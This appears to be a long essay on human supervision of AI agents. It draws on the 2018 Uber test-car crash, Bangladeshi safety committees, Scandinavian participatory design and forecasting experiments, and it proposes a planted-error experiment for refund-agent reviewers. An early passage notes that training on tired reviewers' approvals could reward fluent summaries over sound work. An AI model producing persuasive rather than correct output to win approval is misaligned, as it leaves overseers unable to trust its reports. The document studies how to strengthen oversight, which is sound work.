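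With agents, the decline has several steps. The agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so people start to rely on shortcuts. For example, the experienced developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Such shortcuts save time and usually work, but people who rely on them practise the underlying task less and lose track of what the system is doing, so they find the next error harder to recognise. The agent's developers may then train it on approvals from tired reviewers. If reviewers approve fluent, confident summaries most readily, training will favour such summaries whether or not the work behind them is sound.

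The paper proposes remedies for both the companies that build agents and those that deploy them. Builders can make reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the agent's, ask them what assumption an approval rests on, or group related actions for review together. Employers can require breaks, rotate people between supervised and unaided work, and spread long or risky tasks over several reviewers. They can also drop output targets that penalise careful checking, and make sure reviewers don't benefit personally from approving. Planted errors would show when a reviewer's attention had slipped and she needed rest or retraining.

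A company could also track whether a reviewer approves faster and disagrees less as the day goes on, which might reveal fatigue. The paper acknowledges that managers could use the same data to rate the reviewer.

Supervisors might not choose the most effective safeguards. The paper cites early evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too heavily on AI. A refund team choosing between two screens might well prefer the one that is easier to use but lets errors through. In that case, giving supervisors a say in the design would make supervision more pleasant but less effective, unless they also saw how many planted errors they missed with each screen.

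The paper answers three opposing views. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine user judges a page, whereas an agent's supervisor has to authorise actions while a plan unfolds, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The researchers accept that these would help, but point out that tired people don't read explanations closely and that a wrong explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. The third is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. The paper calls this an undemonstrated prediction and adds that AI trained on human preferences also learns the preferences of inattentive people.

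The reply about adaptation is the weakest. Anthropic's figures show people changing how they supervise as they gain experience, but nobody yet knows whether they end up catching more errors or fewer. The paper reports no experiment, and much of its evidence concerns chatbots, medical software and older automation. It makes a good case that supervision could decay, but a weaker case that supervision of agents generally does. A company could test this by planting errors in the same workers' queues in their first month and again in their twelfth.

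### The Uber test car

Rafaela Vasquez was supervising an Uber self-driving test car when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. When Vasquez started at Uber in 2017, two people rode in each test car. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, while the other used a laptop to follow the car's path and note anything unusual. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the driver. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person to do both, and that the change let it put more cars on the road.

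An Uber spokesperson told CityLab that the second person had only ever taken notes. Two former operators disagreed. One of them, Ryan Kelley, said that co-pilots had kept the driver alert and watched the sidewalks for people about to step out. Uber had dismissed both men for safety infractions and they spoke after the crash, so their account might deserve some suspicion. But the NTSB also found that a second person could have spotted a hazard and reminded the driver of her duties, and that the driver now had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

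Uber could have discovered that drivers weren't watching the road, because a camera in each car faced the driver. But supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually only after somebody had reported a possible violation. The colleague best placed to make such a report no longer rode in the passenger seat. Nobody reported Vasquez, and Uber rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

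On the night of the crash, she was looking down at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. One glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the car hit Herzberg about 23 minutes later. After the crash, Uber installed a system that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when a driver looks away for several seconds. It would presumably have caught the 26.5-second glance. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the collision.

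Some of the operators' other complaints were less relevant to this crash. Operators described driving the same loops for eight to ten hours with one scheduled half-hour break. Kelley said that managers pressed him to skip rests, although Uber said drivers could rest whenever they needed to. Vasquez was about two and a half hours into her shift and had been driving for about 45 minutes of it, and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. Shorter shifts would probably not have saved Herzberg, even if they were sensible for other reasons.

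Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, who managed test operations at Uber, sent a long email warning the head of the self-driving unit and six other executives and lawyers about safety problems. He wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the operator or the technology, and that backup drivers lacked proper training and sometimes kept their jobs after repeated mistakes, according to The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* (2018). Computing's *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving vehicle programme* adds that he complained of near misses that nobody had properly investigated. His proposed remedies included putting a second person back in every car, as Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports.

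The NTSB's findings support part of the warning. Uber's rules called for firing operators who used a phone while operating a car, but the company instead retrained nine of the 18 operators it caught breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Leftlane News quotes Miller as saying that accidents happened "nearly every other day", which is harder to confirm. Uber's records show 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over about 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. Miller may have been counting minor damage, or accidents while a person was driving.

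Miller could reach the people in charge, but they had only five days to act. The better opportunity came in autumn 2017, when Uber was deciding whether to remove the second operator. Consulting the operators then would have given them a hearing, though not a veto. After the crash, Uber brought back the second person, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and allowed any employee to request a suspension of testing over a safety concern. These changes resemble what the operators and Miller had wanted. Still, this is one crash, and people investigated the warnings because somebody died. Warnings that managers ignore without consequence leave no such record, so the case doesn't show how often supervisors' objections are right.

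### What deployment decisions can change

Several causes of poor supervision respond to decisions that an employer makes, though each has a limit.

| Cause | Decision that can change it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Too much work | How many cases go to a person, how many people share them and what else they must do | A team with almost nothing to do may also stop paying attention |
| Too little time per review | How long the timer runs and what happens when it expires | Extra time doesn't make anyone open the order history |
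| No power to stop the agent | Who may block an action or halt the agent, and whether stopping counts against them | The power is useless to someone who hasn't noticed the error |
| Lack of training or practice | Instruction in typical errors and regular work without the agent | Unaided practice costs time, and a new version may bring new errors |
| Blame for reporting mistakes | Which mistakes managers punish and how they use monitoring data | Workers may doubt the promise |

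The experience of Uber's drivers shows that the authority to stop an automated system is not enough on its own. Vasquez could have braked at any moment without asking permission, and she had completed three weeks of training that covered jaywalking pedestrians, but nothing kept her looking at the road. A company makes the same mistake if it gives its refund workers a stop button but no time to read the transcript.

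An agreement about working conditions can't fix other causes of poor supervision. People detect failures less reliably when failures are rare, so supervision gets worse as agents become more reliable, and no employer would make an agent less reliable to keep its supervisors alert. Employers can plant errors to make failures seem more frequent, but this works only as long as the planted errors resemble real ones. Human reaction time is also limited. Uber's self-driving software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and left the driver to respond.

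In that situation the useful decision is to stop depending on a person. Uber had switched off the automatic braking that Volvo built into the car, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere. When Volvo simulated the crash with its own system active and no response from the driver, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and slowed below 10 miles per hour in the other three. For a refund agent, the equivalent is a payment limit that the software enforces even when the worker on shift is looking at something else.

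## Experiments that gave workers a say

Experiments can offer better evidence than a single crash like Uber's on whether consulting workers generally makes work safer. Randomly choosing which workplaces give workers a say prevents well-run companies from selecting themselves into that group. The most relevant experiments involve garment workers, factory staff and students making forecasts, so they apply to agent supervision only by analogy.

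### Safety committees in Bangladesh

In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing 1,134 garment workers. Under intense international pressure, the government changed the labour law that July to require a safety committee in every factory with at least 50 workers. Factory owners resisted because they saw the committees as a step towards collective bargaining. The government took more than two years to publish the detailed rules and then did little to enforce them.

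Each committee has six to 12 members, half workers and half managers. It must meet and assess the factory's risks at least once a quarter, investigate accidents and recommend improvements to the employer. Since the employer decides what to do with the recommendations, the arrangement is closer to consultation than to a right of consent.

Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, tested the effect of making factories run these committees as the law required. The enforcer was the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, formed by 29 clothing buyers including Walmart, Gap and Target. Boudreau randomly chose 41 of 84 supplier factories for the Alliance's enforcement programme, and the other 43 went through it after the study. Two worker members and two management members of each committee received two days of training. The committee then wrote a plan of the activities the law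 required, and for six months the Alliance checked by email, phone and visits that the committee was following the plan. A factory that repeatedly failed to send evidence risked losing all 29 buyers. The Alliance helped fund the research but could not review or veto the paper.

All but one of the factories already had a committee on paper, but a tenth of these committees had never met and only 15 percent had ever carried out a risk assessment. The experiment therefore compares active committees with largely nominal ones, and a supervisors' council that never meets would resemble the nominal ones.

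Because a good committee may also make workers more willing to report injuries, Boudreau used three measures that depend on reporting to different degrees. The main one was a safety index that combined an assessor's checklist of conditions on the factory floor, progress on building repairs, and what workers and managers knew about safety. The second was the visitor logs of the factories' medical clinics, which nobody used for official injury statistics. The third was the injury registers that factories keep for the government, which were the most vulnerable to changes in reporting.

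About five months after the first visit, the factories in the programme complied better with the committee law than the comparison group did, by 0.22 standard deviations, a unit based on how much factories ordinarily differ. For example, 56 percent of their committees had carried out a risk assessment, against 15 percent in the comparison group. Their safety index was about 0.15 standard deviations higher, which Boudreau calls a small effect. Their workers were 9 to 18 percent more likely to be using machines with proper guards and wearing the protective equipment their tasks required. They made no more progress than the comparison group on building repairs, which often needed large investments.

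The other two measures moved in opposite directions. On an average day, about 1.1 percent of workers in the comparison factories visited the clinic. The share was 15 to 16 percent lower in the programme factories, or about nine visits a day instead of 11 in a factory with 1,000 workers. Recorded injuries rose by about a quarter, entirely because of minor injuries. Neither result is firm on its own, because only 62 factories had usable clinic logs and 66 had usable injury registers, and the increase in recorded injuries could easily be due to chance. Together, the results are consistent with factories becoming safer and workers becoming more willing to report injuries.

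Boudreau found no sign that the improvement came with lower wages, employment or productivity. Wages and employment in the two groups differed by less than 2 percent, well within what chance would produce. Estimates of the effect on output per hour were mostly positive, and the data make a loss of more than about 3 percent unlikely. The study can't show whether committees prevent deaths, because no worker died in an accident at any of the factories while it was running.

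It is also unclear how much the workers' voice contributed. Committees in the programme met about twice every three months, compared with 1.3 times in the other factories, and their minutes were somewhat longer and dealt more with decisions and risk assessments. But the worker members didn't report taking a larger part in the meetings, and other workers didn't think the committee had gained authority over safety policy. Boudreau concludes that information flowed better between workers and managers, but finds little evidence that workers gained bargaining power. Alternatively, managers afraid of losing their customers may have paid more attention to safety and acted through the committee. The lack of progress on building repairs is some evidence against this, since frightened managers would presumably have hurried those too, but some factories had almost finished their repairs before the study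 began.

The programme's records should also be read with some caution. The research team found that committees in 13 of 36 factories had not carried out risk assessments that the Alliance's files listed as done. In a couple of cases, the factory had falsified the record. An AI company's log of "supervisor consultations held" could be wrong in the same way.

### The difference that management made

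The average effects combine different results from better-managed and worse-managed factories. Before the programme began, Boudreau asked managers how often they held meetings with workers about production, and used the answers as a rough measure of management quality. The table shows the programme's effects after about five months in the better-managed and worse-managed halves of the sample, in standard deviations. The last column gives the probability of a gap at least this large between the halves if management made no difference.

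| Outcome | Better-managed | Worse-managed | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the committee law | +0.36 | +0.08 | 1 percent |
| Safety indicators | +0.23 | +0.06 | 18 percent |
| Job satisfaction and well-being | −0.03 | −0.27 | 16 percent |

In the better-managed factories, the committees became active and safety improved. In the others, the committees barely changed, safety didn't measurably improve, and workers became less satisfied with their jobs. Only the difference in compliance is statistically clear. The difference in safety is what one would expect if inactive committees achieve nothing, but with about 40 factories in each half, it could be due to chance.

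Boudreau cautiously suggests that workers in badly managed factories may have learned from the failed committee that their employer was unwilling or unable to cooperate. They were also slightly less willing to report accidents to it. For workers who supervise AI agents, consultation that changes nothing might likewise be worse than none. A refund worker who tells a committee why 30 seconds is too short and sees no change for six months may stop mentioning the misread photographs as well.

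Three or four months after the intensive monitoring ended, the programme factories still complied with the law better than the comparison factories, by about as much as before. Their lead in safety had shrunk to 0.08 standard deviations and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The comparison factories had improved in the meantime, perhaps because they expected to be next. Job satisfaction had recovered, and in the better-managed factories it was 0.24 standard deviations higher than in similar factories outside the programme. A company that surveyed its supervisors a few months after starting a council might therefore find lower job satisfaction than it would later in the year.

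The garment workers had a motive to remove hazards that agent supervisors usually lack, because a missing needle guard could injure them. A wrong refund mostly hurts a customer or the company, so supervisors may know just as much about the hazard but care less about removing it, unless they expect to be blamed. Bangladesh's factories had also ignored the committee law until their customers insisted that they follow it, and few companies that use AI agents have customers who would press them to give refund workers a say.

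### Agreeing on new technology and new jobs

The committees in Bangladesh dealt with existing hazards. In *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, written for the OECD, Milanez (2025) studied consultation while people could still change the design of a new system. In a laboratory experiment at three German manufacturing firms, workers took part in a simulation of algorithmic management, meaning software that does some of a manager's work, such as assigning tasks or tracking performance. Changing the simulation affected both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then consulted one another about the design.

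The managers and workers agreed on a version that, in their judgment, improved job quality and kept the firm's productivity gains. Milanez writes that the participants "deem" the gains preserved, which is a weaker claim than saying that output stayed the same on a real production line. People who have just negotiated a compromise have some reason to think well of it. Still, the participants included both the managers who would answer for lost output and the workers who would work with the software, so their agreement is better evidence than either side's opinion alone.

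The experiment shows that such an agreement is possible, but three firms are too few to show how often consultation would produce one. The participants also came from German firms with works councils, where managers are probably used to negotiating about software. Milanez recommends repeating the method with more participants and in other sectors and countries. The method would suit agent supervision well. A company could let its refund team and managers try a simulated queue with different timers and review rates before either side committed to terms, and measure how many errors the team caught under each version instead of asking whether people thought it would work.

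The idea that workers accept changes better when they help plan them goes back at least to the 1940s. *Overcoming Resistance to Change* (Coch and French, 1948) reported an experiment at the Harwood pajama factory in Marion, Virginia, where workers on piece rates often slowed down or quit after the company changed their jobs. One group had no part in planning a change, another took part through representatives, and in two others every member took part. According to Learn2Reinvent's *What One Pajama Factory Story Can Teach Us About Resistance to Change* (2019), output in the group with no say immediately fell to about two-thirds of its previous level and stayed there for 30 days, and 17 percent of the group quit within 40 days. The groups that took part recovered, and none of their members quit in that period.

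The contrast is striking, but the groups were small. The group with no say had 18 members, so 17 percent is three people. The groups did different jobs and were not randomly assigned to treatments. It is also unclear how much say the workers had. Kristiansen and Bloch-Poulsen (2017) re-examined the Harwood experiments in *Participation and Social Engineering in Early Organizational Action Research* and concluded that participation had occurred only "to a certain degree". Management had decided that the jobs would change, and the workers helped decide how.

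French tried again with Joachim Israel and Dagfinn Ås in a Norwegian shoe factory, and in 1960 they reported no difference in output between groups with more say and groups with less. They suggested that the decisions opened to workers had little to do with output, and that some workers didn't see this kind of participation as legitimate. If the first explanation is right, letting a refund team choose the colours on its screen but not the length of the timer probably won't help it catch more errors.

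Both factory studies measured output and acceptance of change, but not vigilance. A team that accepts an AI agent without complaint might have stopped questioning it.

### Control makes people trust an algorithm more

That risk is clearest in a series of experiments on forecasting. People often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it makes fewer than they do, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey looked for a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016; final journal version 2018). In the first of three studies, 288 people estimated how 20 real high school students had ranked on a mathematics test, using nine facts about each student. Participants could earn up to $5 for accuracy. A statistical model was available to help, and the researchers told them its estimates were off by 17.5 percentile points on average.

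Some participants had to choose between relying on the model completely and not using it at all. A second group had the same choice, but could move each of the model's estimates by up to 10 points if they used it. A third could overrule half of its 20 estimates. A last group saw every estimate and could use it however they liked. People were considerably more likely to choose the model if they could change its answers, and they made better forecasts as a result. Dietvorst and colleagues note that people's adjustments often make an algorithm's forecasts worse. Limiting the adjustments kept that damage small, while allowing some persuaded people to use the model, which forecast better than they did.

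In the second study, the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. Participants seemed to want some control, but not necessarily much. In the third study, people who could adjust the model were more satisfied with the process, more likely to think the model was better than they were, and more willing to use it again. Tight limits on adjustments also led to better forecasts once participants had received feedback.

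Letting people adjust the forecasts increased their confidence in the model although the model had not changed, and a slight power to adjust did this about as well as a larger one. This is encouraging for an employer whose staff refuse to use a good tool, but a warning for one who wants staff to catch the tool's errors. A company could give its refund team a token say, such as the right to change a proposed refund by $5, and get supervisors who trust the agent more without having better grounds to. A company also cannot assume that its supervisors start out too distrustful. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer advice from an algorithm to advice from a person, and radiologists in the mammography experiment followed wrong suggestions.

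Whether more reliance helps depends on which decisions the worker stops questioning. In a hypothetical example, an agent decides 1,000 refunds and gets 100 wrong. A distrustful worker overrules 150 decisions, 60 wrong and 90 right, which leaves 130 mistakes: 40 that she missed and 90 that she introduced. She then gets a say in how the agent works, comes to trust it and overrules only 40 decisions, 30 wrong and 10 right. Total mistakes fall to 80, but the agent errors she misses rise from 40 to 70. The shop is worse off than before if the extra 30 include a payment to a fraudster who will come back every week.

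The shop needs a worker who is better at telling good decisions from bad ones. If she overruled the same 60 wrong decisions and only 10 right ones, 50 mistakes would remain. Nothing in the forecasting experiments suggests that control alone makes people better at this. The improvement would have to come from how supervisors use their say, for instance to get more time for difficult cases or regular information about the errors they missed.

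### An experiment for agent supervisors

An experiment on agent supervision could follow the design of the Bangladesh experiment and use measures from automation research. It should randomise whole teams, because a timer or staffing level applies to everyone on a shift and workers talk to one another. Where several factories shared an owner and a site, Boudreau included only one of them, and teams in the same room would need similar treatment.

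If teams with a say caught more errors than teams without one, the reason might be that they had negotiated a longer timer, which a manager could have granted without asking anybody, or that people work more carefully under rules they helped to make. A third group of teams can separate the two explanations.

| Group | Who sets the terms of deployment | What the terms are |
|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | Managers | Whatever managers would have chosen anyway |
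| Formal voice | Managers and elected supervisors, who must both consent | Whatever they agree on |
| Copied terms | Managers | The same terms as a formal voice team, imposed without discussion |

Comparing teams that have a formal say with teams that copy their negotiated terms would measure the effect of having a say, apart from the effect of the terms themselves. Comparing the copying teams with teams that keep their usual practice would show whether the negotiated terms are better. The copying teams would need the same staff and budget as the teams they copy. If they did just as well, other workplaces could adopt the terms without negotiating, although somebody would still have to negotiate them first.

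In the formal voice group, a written procedure would guarantee the arrangement for a year, so that a manager couldn't drop it after a bad month. Each team would elect representatives to meet managers monthly, during working hours, with figures on missed errors and expired timers. Managers would need the representatives' consent on the timer, the share of refunds under review, the power to stop the agent and the handling of error reports, but could still restrict the agent immediately in an emergency. All three groups would have to use the same version of the agent.

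The main outcome would be the share of planted errors that each team stopped. People outside the teams would insert copies of the agent's past mistakes, at a rate of perhaps one in 200 refunds, and block their payment. They would insert these errors before the software selected refunds for review, and count any error that no worker saw as missed. Otherwise a team could improve its score by agreeing to review fewer refunds. Supervisors would know that some refunds were planted errors but not which ones, and managers could not use the results to discipline anyone. The same outsiders would also plant unusual but correct refunds, to identify teams that caught errors by rejecting everything odd.

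How many teams this takes depends mostly on how much teams differ already. A standard approximation for the number in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s² + p(1 − p)/m) / d²

where s is the standard deviation of the true catch rate between teams, p is the average catch rate, m is the number of planted errors per team and d is the smallest improvement worth detecting. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5 percent risk of finding an effect that isn't there and an 80 percent chance of finding one that is. Suppose teams catch 60 percent of planted errors on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, and each receives 200 planted errors. Detecting an improvement of 10 points would then take about 25 teams per group, or 75 altogether. Doubling the planted errors would reduce this only to 24 per group. Detecting an improvement of five points would take 98. A single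 call centre could not run this experiment, but a large company or a group of them could.

Eight workers who each handled 40 refunds a day would need about 125 working days to encounter 200 planted errors. The novelty of the arrangement could wear off in that time, and job satisfaction in Bangladesh changed direction between visits, so the researchers should measure the effect both early and late.

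The researchers would also need to audit ordinary refunds, because planted errors can't show whether a team reduced harm by lowering the agent's payment limit. They would use confidential interviews to study how errors were reported and repair times to measure how quickly they were corrected. Wages, staffing costs and customers' waiting times would show whether any improvement left workers, the employer or customers worse off.

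Recruiting companies may be harder than any of this. A union could help recruit workers, as one of Asia's largest delivery riders' unions did for the field experiment on algorithmic control in *Algorithm as Boss or Coworker?*, but only an employer can change the timer. The employers who volunteered would probably be the ones who already listen to their staff, so the experiment would miss workplaces where managers rarely meet their workers. In Bangladesh, the committees achieved least in such factories. A retailer that buys customer service from many contractors could avoid this problem by requiring all of them to take part, as the clothing buyers did.

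## Participatory design studies

Participatory design involves workers while their software is still being designed. An experiment can give supervisors a say over a timer, but usually only after somebody else has designed the software. Most of the evidence on participatory design consists of case histories, often written by people who took part, and reviews that rely heavily on users' satisfaction with the result. Very little of it measures errors or harm.

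### Unions and computers in Scandinavia

In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union decided to investigate the computer systems that employers were using to plan and control factory work. *The Trade Unions* (Nygaard and Bergo, 1975) calls this the first major research project in Norway that a union ran without employers. *Scandinavian Design* (Ehn) recounts that the original plan was conventional, with two researchers and two union officials doing the research and local unions at four workplaces commenting on it. But the union people found that they couldn't apply the findings to daily work in the factories, so the project was changed to let the local unions choose the problems, with the researchers assisting them.

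Union members at each workplace formed groups that met for two or three hours at least twice a week and did homework between meetings. They began with problems every worker knew and studied planning and data processing when they needed to. One group evaluated its company's planning systems, including one still under development. Others proposed a new way to organise an assembly line or looked at how workers had taken part in planning a new plant.

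The project became best known for the technology agreements that followed. Ehn dates the first, a local one, to early 1974, while Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1995), in *User Participation and Democracy*, place it in 1973 at a firm called Viking Askim. In April 1975 the national federations of unions and employers signed a general agreement. Managers had to tell union representatives about computer systems in language nonspecialists could understand, and early enough for them to respond before management carried out its decisions. The representatives gained access to hardware and software documentation, and many workplaces elected "data shop stewards" to deal with such matters. The agreement gave unions a right to information and consultation, but management didn't need their consent. A refund team with the same agreement could read the agent's instructions before the shop switched it on, but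 couldn't stop the shop from doing so.

A Swedish project called DEMOS, which began in 1975, showed that a union could have seats in management's working groups and still have little influence. The State Railways wanted to introduce a planning system at its engine repair shop in Örebro. The system would divide repairs into tiny steps, such as crawling into position and removing a cotter pin, and specify how long each should take. Union representatives sat in every project group, but after two years the union was still dissatisfied with its influence. In March 1976 it set up its own investigation with 14 participants.

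At first the union asked the DEMOS researchers only to check the timings. In their discussions, the union and the researchers came to see a bigger problem, that the system could take the skill out of the work. The investigation also found that repairers wasted time looking for tools and spare parts, which timing the work would not fix. The union demanded a halt until both sides had agreed on how to design and use the system. Management officially accepted this and appointed planning groups in which, according to Ehn, the repair workers did the design themselves. They proposed that everyone learn the whole job, from dismantling to final installation, and that teams plan their own work.

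Agent supervisors could easily start where the Örebro union did. They might bargain for months over whether the timer should run for 30 or 90 seconds and never ask why a person is approving those refunds at all. The investigation's long-term effect is less certain. A later evaluation credits the union's work, the agreement and a real dialogue with management, but the shop also got a new managing director who already shared much of the union's view.

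UTOPIA, which began in 1981, was more ambitious. Its researchers had concluded that existing technology left unions too few good options, so they set out with the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union to design new technology for laying out newspaper pages and processing images. According to Lundin's *Designing Democracy* (2011), about 15 people took part. The researchers and the graphic workers first taught each other their trades and visited newspapers, laboratories and vendors together. The researchers then tried to describe the work with the usual information-flow diagrams, but the graphic workers found these too abstract to be useful. Mock-ups worked much better. The workers showed what they needed by laying out pages, using paper boxes as the mouse and laser printer and drawings or slides as the screen.

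Working through real tasks on paper mock-ups is probably the Scandinavian projects' most useful technique for agent supervision, because it is cheap and reveals things that people don't think to mention. For example, a refund worker could go through last week's disputes on paper screens while a colleague timed her. She might discover that she always wants to see the photograph before the agent's proposal.

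The UTOPIA group delivered a specification to Liber, a state-owned Swedish company, which developed a pilot system but ran short of money and sold the rights. Accounts differ on whether the system was ever used. Bjerknes and Bratteteig write that nobody used it. In *The Collective Resource Approach*, Kraft and Bansler (1992) write that the newspaper Aftonbladet bought the technology, but its managers refused to adopt the work organisation that went with it, and the journalists' union also opposed the experiment. Ehn, who led the project, mentions trials at several newspapers, so the disagreement may be about whether a trial counts as use. In any case, the workers' design for the system got further than their ideas about how to divide the work.

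UTOPIA's written requirements for new technology had more practical effect, because unions used them in bargaining. Lundin also cites a 1990 observation that Swedish graphic workers had kept their occupations to a considerably greater extent than those in English-speaking countries. Sweden's strong unions might have achieved that without the project.

The project also shows that giving one group of workers a say can leave another worse off. Bjerknes and Bratteteig criticise UTOPIA for supporting the graphic workers' craft while neglecting the typists, who were women and whose work depended on journalists not having computers. A refund team that designed its own queue might likewise send the angriest customers to colleagues on the phones, who had no part in the design.

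### What counts as success

Researchers have studied for decades whether systems turn out better when users help develop them. Bano and Zowghi (2014), in *A Systematic Review on the Relationship between User Involvement and System Success*, found 87 empirical studies published between 1980 and 2012. Involvement helped in 52, did harm in 12, and had an uncertain effect in 23. Earlier reviews were less favourable. A review of 22 studies up to 1981 found a benefit in 36 percent, and another that added 19 studies up to 1992 found a benefit in 37 percent.

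Such counts give a small benefit the same weight as a large one. *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development* (He and King, 2008) statistically combined the results of 82 studies and described participation as "minimally-to-moderately beneficial". Participation had a stronger effect on people's attitudes and behaviour than on productivity.

The studies differ in whom they count as users. Participatory design counts only the operational workers whom a system affects, while Joint Application Development, another popular method, also counts managers. A study could therefore find that user involvement works even though no ordinary worker was involved.

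Success is just as loosely defined, and Bano and Zowghi note that researchers often measure it by whether users accept the system and are satisfied with it. Those measures may be good enough for a word processor, whose users soon notice when it loses their documents, but a supervisor seldom learns which errors she missed, so her rating can't take them into account. A team supervising refund decisions could therefore give a high rating to a review screen that is easy to use but lets many errors through, and the survey would leave out the customers who were wrongly refused.

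In participatory ergonomics, workers identify the strenuous or dangerous parts of their own jobs and redesign them to prevent injury. *Effectiveness of participatory ergonomic interventions on health outcomes* (Rivilis et al., 2008) reviewed 12 studies of adequate quality. It found partial to moderate evidence that the approach reduces muscle and joint symptoms, injuries and compensation claims, and absence from work, but could not determine precisely by how much.

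A large randomised trial published the same year found no benefit. In *A randomised controlled trial on whether a participatory ergonomics intervention could prevent musculoskeletal disorders*, Haukka and co-authors (2008) studied 504 workers in 119 Finnish kitchens. Over 11 to 14 months, workers in 59 of the kitchens identified strenuous tasks and looked for ways to lighten them, which led to 402 changes. The other 60 kitchens were the comparison group. Every three months, workers in both groups answered questions about pain in seven parts of the body, fatigue after work and sick leave. The two groups didn't differ systematically on any of these measures during the programme or in the year after it.

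The programme failed even though the kitchen workers contributed ideas and each kitchen made about seven changes. The changes didn't reduce the workers' perceived workload, and Haukka and co-authors suggest that prevention may require a more thorough redesign of how kitchens organise their work. Similarly, a refund team could make seven improvements to its screen while each worker still had to handle four conversations at once. If the company reported only how many of the team's suggestions it had adopted, the programme would look like a success.

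### A claims system in British Columbia

In the 1990s the Workers' Compensation Board of British Columbia, a public insurer in Canada, replaced its paper claim files with an electronic system called E-File. The board's staff weigh evidence and decide whether injured workers should receive money, so their work is more like a refund desk's than newspaper layout is. E-File only stored documents and routed them to the right people.

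The two sides began with little trust. The union had helped discredit an earlier plan to scan the files, and a strike had led to several years of conflict. In the summer of 1995 they nevertheless agreed on a contract clause about new technology, described in Painter's *Socio-Technical Design of Knowledge Work & IT*. The clause protected the employment and wages of affected staff, though not their existing jobs. It also required "constructive and meaningful consultation" about problems from any change that affected a significant number of employees. Managers kept the final decision. That autumn the two sides set up a joint forum, which met monthly or every two weeks and hired Painter as its facilitator.

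In November 1995, a pilot office of 35 people received the first version of the system, which they had hardly helped design. It could display only one document at a time, and some of the staff were "horrified". They recorded its faults, systems analysts moved in next door, and staff eventually spent up to a fifth of their time on developing the system. Within weeks, the project team, encouraged by the forum, argued for building a replacement. Employees from several offices then proposed functions, judged screen layouts and wrote test cases. When the developers presented a claim log with room for only 255 characters, the users objected and eventually got a longer one. Staff in the pilot office tried the new system from December 1996, and other offices started to receive it the following spring, a year late but almost exactly on budget.

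The forum dealt with more than software. Early on, it ruled out silent remote monitoring of employees' telephone work. Under its mandate, staff in the pilot office redesigned a new customer service job so that people alternated between answering calls and processing simple claims. Managers sometimes overruled the forum. In 1997, against its analysis, they moved decisions on complex claims from six offices into one central unit, but after a trial they settled on a decentralised structure. A right of consent might have saved staff an unnecessary move, but it might also have prevented the trial that convinced management.

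After three years, 91 percent of staff considered E-File better than paper. The average time to pay an accepted claim fell from 22–28 days to 16–19 days, and clients' satisfaction rose from 70 percent or less to 80 percent. The cost of short-term disability claims rose during the rollout, then fell to 25 percent below its earlier rate. However, a third of users reported eye or vision problems that they blamed on working with E-File.

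Painter worked for both parties and had no similar insurer to compare the board with. Electronic files would probably have sped up payments even without consultation. None of these figures measures whether staff decided more claims correctly, which would matter most for supervising an agent.

The employment guarantee may be the part most worth copying. The board eventually had a third as many file clerks and a quarter as many clerks screening calls, but almost all the displaced employees moved into better-paid jobs. More than three-quarters of staff said the guarantee had made them more accepting of E-File. Agent supervisors with the same guarantee would have less reason to exaggerate an agent's errors to keep their jobs.

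### Designing the oversight of AI

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), 12 people checked an AI system's work and then designed a better screen for doing so. They were computer science students and psychology researchers who had all graded students' work, but without AI. They met in four groups of three for two two-hour sessions. In the first, each group had 20 minutes to check the marks that OpenAI's o4-mini model had given to 82 test answers. The participants then discussed how they had approached the task and what they had needed. In the second, each group made a paper mock-up, much as the newspaper workers had done four decades earlier. No managers took part, unlike in Milanez's OECD experiment.

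Participants had twenty minutes to check the AI's marks on 82 answers, which is less than 15 seconds each. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's, but soon realised this was impossible. They then looked for the answers most worth checking, such as those with full marks or none. In one group, one person checked answers with full marks and felt bad about taking points away from students, while another tried to make sure that nobody failed because of an AI error, and had a better time. Each would have missed the errors that the other was looking for. An employer who lets each supervisor choose what to check won't know which kinds of error are getting through, so it seems better for supervisors and managers to decide this together.

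Faas and colleagues grouped the participants' requests under four headings. They raise the last drawback in the table themselves, and the others are inferences from the designs.

| Request | What participants drew | Possible drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A clear role | A button to finish the whole task, with no accept button for each answer | The log no longer shows which answers anyone examined |
| Insight into the AI | Confidence scores, highlighted passages and the AI's grading policy | Errors the AI is confident about get the least attention |
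| Meaningful work | A separate area for special cases and progress bars towards small goals | People may hurry to fill the bar |
| Contact with colleagues and the AI | A board for sharing odd answers, a chatbot with a human name and a dancing penguin | People may trust a human-like AI too much |

Some participants found that being able to act on each answer tempted them back into grading everything, so removing the accept button might improve their attention. But it would also remove the record of individual approvals that AWS recommends keeping. Consulting only supervisors would hide this conflict between what they want from the screen and what auditors want.

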